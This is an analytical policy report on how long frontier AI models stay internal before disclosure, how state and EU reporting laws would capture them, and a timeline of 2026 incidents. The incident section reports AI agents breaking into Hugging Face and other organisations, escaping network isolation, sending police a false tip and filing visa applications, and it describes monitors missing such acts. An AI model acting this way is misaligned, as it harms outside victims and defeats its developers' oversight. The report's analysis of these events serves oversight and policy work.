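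GPT-4 has the longest known disclosure delay of the five. OpenAI finished the main stage of training about seven months before release, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post by Buck, who writes under his first name for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says the model was available internally for six months. In the five weeks before release, some people used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft had built an early version into its Bing search engine and did not name the model until launch day.

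Something similar may have happened in autumn 2026. A Vietnamese news report, Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*, describes a usage page from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The page listed an unannounced model, labelled GPT-6.2 Astra, as having handled 19.8 per cent of one account's requests in the week to 1 November. OpenAI had not confirmed that such a model existed.

OpenAI announced o3 and its test scores in December 2024 and released the model to outsiders 117 days later. How long staff had used it before the announcement is unknown.

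The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview through a leak. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that a default setting in Anthropic's content management system had left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone. They included drafts of an announcement that described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking. By 27 March, Fortune had published the story and Anthropic had confirmed that it was testing a new model. The leak cut the disclosure delay from 42 days to about 31 and, unlike many leaks, gave outsiders a rough idea of what to worry about. Other supposed leaks are worthless. Kiến Thức describes files that somebody posted online as a half-trained successor to Mythos, but they were fake and probably contained random numbers.

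OpenAI revealed its latest mathematics model much faster. The company had been training it since 28 August 2026, according to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. They set the model to work on all the open ones, and its agents had a solution to one on 5 September, after about 88 hours. The public learned about the model on 8 September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the result.

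That gives a disclosure delay of 11 days from the stated start of training, or 7 from the first dated use. Both figures may be too low, because a model that could do this within days was presumably developed from an earlier one, whose dates are unknown. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". So OpenAI already had a more capable model when it launched Astra on 3 September.

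The access delay for the same model has not ended. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts of the model's results in October. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* still described the model as unreleased on 24 November, 88 days after the stated start of training.

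These five models are a poor sample because the table can include only models that their developers or leaks have revealed. The longest disclosure delays may belong to models that are still secret. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had released nothing by the middle of 2026. If it has a capable model, the delay for that model began at an unknown date and hasn't ended. Leaving out such developers makes the average delay look shorter than it is.

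### Why access still matters

A report may still reveal what a model can do after the public learns that it exists. OpenAI has told the world a great deal about how well its unreleased model does mathematics, but those manuscripts don't show whether it can break into a power company's computers, and outsiders can't test this themselves. A report on a model's capabilities could therefore be useful even months after the announcement, as long as outsiders still lack access to the model.

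Critics of delayed release also stress that outsiders can learn about a model by using it. *Model access for third parties* (2026) points out that the strongest internal models were not available to the public at any price in late June 2026. Even after general release, outsiders face refusals, usage limits and high prices that may not apply to staff, and they often can't train the model further on their own tasks.

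Foreign governments may wait even longer. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found that the companies sometimes released models late, or not at all, in the EU and UK. British officials can read an American system card the day it comes out, but British companies may be unable to use the model to test their own defences.

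### The two-month estimate

The America First Policy Institute says undisclosed models had a lead of about two months in early 2026, but it doesn't explain who measured this or how. It says staff need weeks to prepare a model for the public, which is roughly consistent with two months. However, its one dated example, o3, took four months to go from announcement to release.

The closest published figure is Buck's guess of 2.5 months. This is his answer to how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job at a frontier company, with all the private information employees normally get. Company employees he has asked gave similar answers, but he says he is not very sure of the number and would like someone to do a proper survey.

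Buck is measuring something else, so this doesn't confirm the institute's estimate. He thinks the most valuable inside information is about how companies train their models to behave and how they deal with problems. He doubts that employees now hear about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders do. He is also unusually well informed for an outsider because he talks to company researchers all the time. An official without those contacts would gain more than 2.5 months by seeing what the companies see.

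People inside the companies have a stake in how large the gap appears. In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the models in the labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, a remark Willison quoted on his blog. She presented this as a merit of the company's approach and gave no figure for the gap.

Two months is a plausible guess for a typical model in early 2026, but it would have been a bad guess for Mythos Preview, which the public still could not use after four months. This estimate measures the lead over *public* models, so it corresponds to the access delay. A report would provide the full two months of extra warning only if the company said nothing about the model until release.

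### From months to capability

Each month that a new model is used inside a company before the public knows matters more when models are improving quickly. One way to measure the pace is to track METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In August 2025 AI Frontiers reported that time horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. METR later estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months for the period since 2023.

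If the horizon doubles every *T* months, a delay of *d* months multiplies it by 2^(*d*/*T*):

| Delay | Increase in task length, doubling every 4 months | Increase in task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |
| 42 days | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 2.0 times |

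At the faster pace, a company two months ahead of the public has a model that can do tasks about 1.4 times as long. If the best public model can do a task that takes a person ten hours, the company's can do one that takes about fourteen. A company that held a model back for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would have one that can do tasks 3.4 times as long. GPT-4's lead was probably smaller, since progress was slower then.

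The same formula can also convert a difference in capability into a delay. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) guessed in April that the best public models could do tasks of a bit over an hour with 80 per cent reliability, and the best internal ones tasks of a bit under two hours. Internal models were about two months ahead if those phrases mean 70 and 100 minutes, or three months ahead if they mean 65 and 110 minutes. This fits the America First Policy Institute's figure but adds only a little support, because the inputs are also guesses.

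Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. The Redwood post says that the best models now do so well on METR's tasks that the 50 per cent measurement is unreliable. The 80 per cent version increasingly depends on niche tasks unlike most software engineering or AI research. A model's horizon can also vary widely with the type of work. The post's author guesses that Anthropic's best internal model matched a company engineer about half the time on ordinary tasks of around five hours. With a lot of computing power, AI systems could often finish easily checked tasks, such as large but straightforward programming projects, that would take the best human experts months.

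The formula also assumes steady improvement, but individual models arrive in jumps. Anthropic called Mythos a "step change". A company may have nothing much better than its public model for two months and then finish one that is far ahead, and the average of 1.4 would describe neither situation. A government also can't infer from a 40 per cent increase in task length whether the model can break into a browser.

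Epoch AI's capabilities index, a broader measure, suggests a similar scale. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 equaled 8 points on this index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Two months of progress would then be an improvement users would notice, equal to roughly half that difference, or a third if the lag is six months, as Epoch AI's stricter test found.

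### What makes companies wait

Some delay is unavoidable. The America First Policy Institute explains that engineers have to train a new model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it at the tasks customers care about. Safety work can make the delay much longer. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. In 2026 it held back parts of GPT-6 Astra for several weeks to build stronger protections, and at first limited the most advanced hacking features to vetted users, according to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026).

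Cost can also delay a release. According to Anthropic's leaked drafts, Mythos was very expensive to serve, and the company wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether talk of danger might be a cover story for a shortage of computing power. Both explanations could be true, but the difference matters to a forecaster because getting more chips should ease a shortage without making a dangerous model any safer.

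Governments can also prolong the delay before the public can use a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all users. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, and the controls on it lasted until 30 June.

Restricted access can make the public wait longer to use a model without making them wait longer to hear about it. The institute thinks that programmes for selected partners are probably widening the gap between what companies and the public can use. But a developer can hardly hope to keep a model secret once roughly 50 organisations have it, as with Mythos Preview, so it may as well publish a system card.

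Safety measures that slow training can narrow the gap between a company's best internal model and the models it sells, because the models it sells can catch up a little while the internal one isn't improving. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after an internal research model got past its network isolation. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic put off the main training of a recent model to strengthen security.

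Companies might keep a model for their own research, which could lengthen both delays far more than testing does. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 researchers, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers. Some thought companies might sell weaker versions and keep the full model for themselves. One participant gave a reason beyond cost for keeping a model internal: rivals could distil it if it were released, whereas the company could distil it privately into the cheaper models it sells.

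In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep their companies' strongest future models for internal use only. Neither company had decided to do so. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### What makes them hurry

A company earns nothing from customers who can't use its model, and a rival may release something better while the company waits. Buck thinks this is why companies now tend to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them. He says OpenAI probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months any more.

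Companies are releasing models more often. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, calculates that Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. This is good evidence of competition, but only weak evidence that models spend less time inside the company before release. Anthropic could release a model every 29 days even if each had already been in internal use for 116 days, as long as it had about four unreleased models at any time.

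Competition for credit can shorten the disclosure delay and leave the access delay unchanged. Rumours that others had succeeded prompted OpenAI to work on the Millennium problems, and it announced its result three days after its agents found it. Daily Sabah's summary of the Axios report mentions a similar case at Anthropic, where a mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium problems. Both companies revealed how good their models were at mathematics without selling access to them. A company has much less to gain from announcing that its model is unusually good at helping to make a virus.

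Among models with usable dates, the disclosure delay fell from about seven months for GPT-4 to 42 days for Mythos Preview (31 if the leak counts as disclosure) and 11 days for the mathematics model. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, especially since models that remain undisclosed can't be counted. The access delay has not fallen in the same way. The public got GPT-4 after about seven months, still could not use Mythos Preview after four months, and has waited almost three months so far for the mathematics model.

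Buck expects the pressure to release quickly to weaken if one company pulls clearly ahead, perhaps because its models are speeding up its research. That company could keep its best model to itself without losing customers to competitors. Each month of secrecy would also hide more progress. If the faster research cut the doubling time from four months to two, the length of tasks models can complete would double during two months of secrecy, instead of growing 1.4 times, and would grow about 11 times during seven months.

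## What current reporting rules would reveal, and when

A company can use a model for weeks or months before the public learns about it, so a reporting rule gives extra warning only if a report is due during that time. California's rules have applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has required notices and incident reports from developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The US federal government has no general reporting law for AI developers, only a voluntary testing scheme and a recent demand that companies report incidents.

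### Three state laws and the EU's rules

New York and Illinois patterned their laws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall on *large frontier developers*, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced an earlier text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with the present one. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and was the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

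In all three states, a company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, which means making it available for outsiders to use. Use by the company's own staff does not count as deployment, nor does giving outsiders the model mainly for evaluation. A limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview, whose partners used the model to look for flaws in software, probably would count.

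The EU's AI Act also requires a notice based on a model's size, which can be due before anyone knows what the model can do. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the threshold, which is a tenth of the American figure. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a model the size of GPT-5 would need a notice in the EU but no report in California.

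| Report | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Recipient | Covers models only staff use? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (all three states) | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | On or before deployment | The public | No | Yes, with redactions |
| Internal-use summary (all three states) | The calendar | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | State emergency agency (California, Illinois); Department of Financial Services (New York) | Yes | No |
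| Incident report (California) | Discovering a critical safety incident | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes | Only in an anonymised yearly report, from 2027 |
| Incident report (New York, Illinois) | Having good reason to believe that one has occurred | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Department of Financial Services (New York); emergency agency and attorney general (Illinois); for 24-hour notices, as in California | Yes | Only in an anonymised yearly report, from 2028 (New York) or 2029 (Illinois) |
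| Notification (EU) | Meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or learning that a model will | Evidence that the model meets it | Two weeks | European Commission | Unclear | Only a list of such models |
| Serious-incident report (EU) | A serious incident | Relevant facts and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Unclear | No duty to publish |

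The internal-use summary is the only regular state report on unreleased models. In California, a company can replace the usual three-month schedule with another reasonable one if it tells the state in writing. In New York and Illinois, the agency has to agree to the change. Illinois does not require companies to publish their safety frameworks until 2028, but its law sets no separate starting date for the summaries, so they appear to be due from 2027.

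New York and Illinois also make large developers file a statement listing their names, addresses, owners and contacts. Officials can learn from it whom to contact, but not which models a developer has.

A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $1 million in California. In New York and Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### What the words cover

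The state reports depend on two definitions, and both leave out things a government would want to know early. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
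- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

Read literally, this leaves out a criminal who closely supervises a model while using it to break into a hospital. A developer may well assess that danger anyway, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, but the state laws don't require it to include the result in an internal-use summary. The omission is odd because skilled people working with a model are likely to be dangerous before the model can do everything alone.

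Three of the four kinds of *critical safety incident* require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

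A frightening test result does not count as an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California does not require a company to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger may appear in the next quarterly summary, but discovering it does not trigger a reporting deadline.

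The EU's duty to report incidents is looser. Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "relevant information" about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". A fixed number of days would be easier to enforce, but a company that waited 15 days to report that a model had escaped onto the internet would have difficulty arguing that it had met the EU's standard.

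### What Washington can learn

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 reporting threshold that the states later adopted, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the federal government would have received the earliest notice, learning of a January training run the previous summer or autumn. The order has since been revoked, so no federal rule requires that notice, and the only compulsory notice of a large American training run goes to EU officials in Brussels.

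The remaining scheme, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary and allows for testing models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finished the testing framework by the start of August but had not published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. Sam Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

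The scheme could still give officials better information than any of the state reports, because officials can test the model themselves. Outsiders have no way to judge whether it does. The Center for Democracy & Technology has asked the White House to publish the framework, partly so people can see how the government interprets the law.

A company that declines the invitation has few federal reporting duties. According to a September explainer from the broadcaster CNA, no broad federal rule requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new abilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data are exposed. These rules protect investors and customers. Neither would require a company to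 report a model that had learned to break into browsers but had not yet done so.

In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force stated that reporting and fixing AI incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying an Axios story, adds that the account mentioned no penalty and no way to monitor compliance. For now this is more political pressure than a rule, though the force's recommendations could make it a rule.

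A federal rule could also change what the states receive. All three state laws let the authorities accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if it is at least as strict, and the federal standard can be a guidance document. A company that chose this option in California might report only to the federal government. New York would still require the company to send the state a copy at the same time. Illinois would accept federal reporting only if the federal rules also required independent audits.

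Congress is considering several bills. One, according to CNA, would make companies report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if it has caused no harm. Another would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would let officials request a developer's code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper point out that this bill could not be enforced until a company releases a system externally, and that officials would have to know which companies to ask.

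Anthropic has written its own bill. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, it would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely. The government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Routine outside review could reveal undisclosed models if evaluators see them before the company decides to release them. The power to block releases would not cover models that a company chose not to release.

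### One model, from January to May

A hypothetical large American developer trains a model in January 2027, using 3 × 10^26 operations. Its staff start using the model on 1 February. On 15 February its testers find that the model can break into fully updated web browsers without human help. The company announces the model and puts it on sale on 10 May. It operates in all three states and plans to sell in Europe.

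The EU notice comes first. If managers approve the training run on 20 December, knowing that the model will pass the threshold, the notice is due by 3 January. It has to contain only "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the requirement, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The Commission learns that a very large model is coming and who is making it. This timing assumes that the duty applies before the company offers the model in Europe, which is disputable. American officials receive nothing about the model at this point.

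In February, the company does not have to report that it has started using the model internally. It does not have to report the discovery about browsers either, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer. The company may still choose to tell the browsers' makers or the government.

If the company reports by calendar quarter, its first internal-use summary is due on 31 March, 44 days after the testers' discovery and 40 days before the announcement. This is the first compulsory report that might reveal what the model can do. However, the company has to summarise only the assessments it has made. If it is still assessing the new model at the end of March, it could leave the model out until the next summary on 30 June, 51 days after the announcement.

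The summary might also be vague. The laws don't require it to name models or include test scores, so a company could write only that it had assessed the hacking abilities of its internal models and found its safeguards adequate. The company can't legally make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but a short summary can be accurate and still give readers very little information.

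The company may offer the model for federal testing from about 10 April, 30 days before release. If it does, federal officials could find the browser attacks themselves and warn the browser makers a month before the announcement.

Suppose also that on 5 April, during ordinary work, the model hides its actions from its monitoring software in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The company must tell New York and Illinois by 8 April and California by 20 April. The EU might also require a report, depending on whether the event counts as a serious incident. If the model instead got into another company's computers without deceiving anyone and did only minor damage, none of the state laws would require an incident report.

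The company publishes its transparency report by 10 May, with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. System cards usually contain much more than the rules require, so the public may learn about the browser attacks in detail. The model is on sale by then, though perhaps with safeguards that stop customers from using it for such attacks.

If the company had kept the model for its own staff, the quarterly summaries might have been the only regular information about it that anyone outside the company received.

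None of these rules would show how much the model was speeding up the company's research. AI R&D automation is not a catastrophic risk under the state definitions unless it leads to one of the listed dangers. The rules would also reveal training methods only by chance. The state rules would not cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however dangerous it was.

### Who would hear about it

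Even a good summary on 31 March would help only if it reached someone who could act on it. California's reporting section, as reproduced at Counsel Stack, lets the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies. It gives no similar permission for internal-use summaries and requires the office to restrict those to staff with a specific need to know. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes the same distinction.

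New York's rules are more helpful. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* lets the office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and take into account the need to coordinate a response. A New York official who read about the browser attacks could therefore alert a federal cybersecurity agency.

No state law sets out how an official would warn a browser's maker. The state offices have a secure inbox and some discretion, but no equivalent of the working groups of defenders that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed. An official might find a lawful way to warn the maker, but would have to improvise, using up lead time.

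### Gaps around internal deployment

In January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, Kwon and Casper examined the EU, California and New York rules and the federal risk evaluation bill. They found three weaknesses in how these measures cover internal deployment.

It is unclear which internal uses of a model the rules cover. California and New York require a company's safety framework to explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. A hundred engineers using a model every day is presumably extensive use. Ten researchers running thousands of copies might be as well, or the company might call it an experiment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the coverage of internal use as recognizing that models can be dangerous without reaching the public. But a framework describes general procedures and can satisfy the law without mentioning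 any particular model.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but its definition of putting a system into service includes the developer's "own use". A model that writes a company's training code could therefore count as exempt research or as a system in service.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, is meant to settle this by having them manage serious risks throughout a model's life. Kwon and Casper conclude that it still requires detailed capability assessments only for external release, and that high-level policy documents are enough for internal models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, read the Code more broadly and list it with the California and New York laws as requiring reports on the risks of internal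 use. If Kwon and Casper are right, EU regulators would learn in January that the imaginary model existed but wouldn't get a detailed assessment of its capabilities until May.

Another weakness is that the rules are written as if a model stays the same between reports. A company selling a model has to keep it fairly stable because customers build products on it, but staff can retrain an internal model every night, connect it to other systems and let it launch its own experiments. California and New York do not specify which changes companies must disclose before the next quarterly summary, and companies decide when a model has changed substantially. Twelve small weekly improvements could add up to a large one that no single report described.

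Staff may also use a version of the model that customers never get. Kwon and Casper note that companies keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for internal research. An assessment of the product, which has refusals and filters, would understate what an employee with bad intentions could do.

The third weakness is that officials cannot check what companies report. They receive summaries without the underlying test data, and they have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist. They cannot ask a good question about an undisclosed model without information that only the company has.

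Illinois has since partly addressed this. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company must check every year whether it has followed the rules, including the duty to send internal-use summaries. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. A yearly audit will almost always come too late to warn anyone about a particular model, but it may still improve the warnings companies give, because a company that expects an auditor to compare its summary with the full assessment has good reason not to leave out the worst findings.

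### A better trigger

The IAPS guide by Maheshwari and colleagues is for the company safety teams that must write these reports and the officials and auditors who read them. It proposes one format that would meet the rules in California, New York and the EU. Companies could generally focus on their most capable or most dangerous internal model, which would keep the reports short. They would send some details, such as signs that an employee might misuse a model, mainly to regulators in confidence.

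The guide's most useful recommendation for early warning is that whenever a company internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, it should write a new report arguing that the model is safe to use. The state laws instead require a report every three months.

As a rough model, suppose a company uses a model internally for *d* days before announcing it, files a summary every *Q* days, and begins internal use at a random point between filings. The chance that a summary falls due before the announcement is *d*/*Q*, or certainty if *d* is longer than *Q*. The average warning is *d*²/(2*Q*) days if *d* is shorter than *Q*, and *d* − *Q*/2 days if it is longer. The table compares summaries filed every 91 days (*Q* = 91) with a report due one week after internal use begins.

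| Internal use before the announcement | Chance that a quarterly summary comes first | Average warning from quarterly summaries | Warning from a report due after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI's mathematics model) | 12% | Less than 1 day | 4 days |
| 42 days (Claude Mythos Preview) | 46% | 10 days | 35 days |
| 98 days (the imaginary model) | 100% | 52 days | 91 days |

These figures assume that every report describes the new model fully and that no leak comes first, so they may overstate how much early warning either schedule would give. For Mythos Preview, a summary due at the end of the calendar quarter would have arrived on 31 March 2026, seven days before the official announcement but at least four days after the press published the leak.

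IAPS's trigger relies on the company to decide when a model is substantially more capable, and a company in a hurry might decide that its latest version was only a small improvement. A rule could require both a report soon after any major new model enters internal use and a quarterly summary covering whatever the company had judged too minor to report.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) treats SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain the means to check. By that standard, the law could succeed even if it never gave advance notice of a dangerous model.

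But they also think that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They list how to sort the incoming incident information among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages risk for years. Sorting matters for early warning because an office that treats every filing as routine will be slow to notice an urgent one.

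### What the reports have revealed so far

The public cannot yet tell whether California's reports have given any warning. A company that kept to calendar quarters would have sent its third internal-use summary by the end of September 2026, but neither the summaries nor the incident reports are public. CalMatters (2025) expected legislators and the governor to see the incident reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, though the act allows but does not require the state to share them.

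The first anonymised report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, California's register of official reports listed none as filed under its entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report has to cover only critical safety incidents, so it could accurately record none even if several companies had told the state about dangerous internal models that year. New York and Illinois will let their agencies add anything else they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. California's act does not require the office that receives summaries of internal use to publish even how many it has received.

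## Whether developers report what they would rather keep quiet

Outsiders can't see what companies have told California, but several incidents became public in 2026 in other ways. For these, we can see who noticed the problem, who spoke first and how long each step took. Critics and supporters of reporting rules both assume that someone would catch a company that hid something.

### The incidents of 2026

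| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected or a government knew | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July; one team saw early signs in late May | Hugging Face knew by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal, Australia | June | — | 10 September | — | — |
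| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model breaks into another organisation | January | August | — | September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | The police |
| Anthropic agents submit 20 US visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | By 9 October | The press |
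| Google events | May | — | — | September, when Google confirmed them | — |

Dashes mark missing dates.

During a security test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free* quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the agents were inside for about two and a half days. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. By then Hugging Face had told the public about the attack.

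OpenAI might have known much sooner. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic about that report and Anthropic's own incidents. Casar (2026) points out that an OpenAI team saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but nobody escalated it. OpenAI has said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

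OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and had found three break-ins by the next day. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine.

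The October disclosures concerned smaller matters. On 18 July a Claude model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police told the public on 9 October, before Anthropic's own report. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* credits the New York Times with the earlier report on the visa applications. In both cases Anthropic had already told the government body concerned, so the police and the newspaper probably informed the public at most a day or two before Anthropic did.

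Sources disagree on when 19 of the 20 visa applications were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates them to August 2025, but HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026, three months after the other application. The table uses the later date. If the earlier one is right, Anthropic took more than a year to notice the 19 applications.

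### Late discovery and late notice

A government can hear about an incident late because the developer didn't notice it right away, or because the developer noticed and waited. The *discovery lag* is the time from the incident to the developer's discovery of it, and the *notice lag* is the time from discovery until the developer tells those affected or a government. Where a source gives only a month, the figures below cover every possible day in that month, and "late September" means 21 to 30 September.

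| Incident | Discovery lag | Notice lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 days from the end of the attack | About 1 day, to the public |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins | 85–114 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic's January break-in | 182–242 days | Unknown |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa application in May | 113–152 days | 8–17 days |

Australia's government learned of the Medicare incident 72 to 101 days after it happened, and the Google events became public after 93 to 152 days. Without knowing when the developers found out, nobody can tell how much of each delay came before that and how much came after.

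In the cases with usable dates, most of the delay came before the developer discovered the incident. The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. They waited 81 days, and for the first 72 Anthropic did not know it had anything to report. If New York's 72-hour deadline had covered such a minor event, the police would have heard six days sooner.

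Better monitoring helps developers discover incidents sooner. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. It also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. Those that can block a model while it works reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but one type that reads records afterwards would have missed the break-in by Mythos 5, the incident that most concerned the company.

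A reporting duty can still indirectly help companies discover incidents, because one company's report may prompt another to look. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and it is hard to say when it would have started otherwise. Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. If OpenAI had reported its team's observation in late May, other developers might have checked their records then. One of Anthropic's three break-ins took place in June, so an earlier check might have prevented it.

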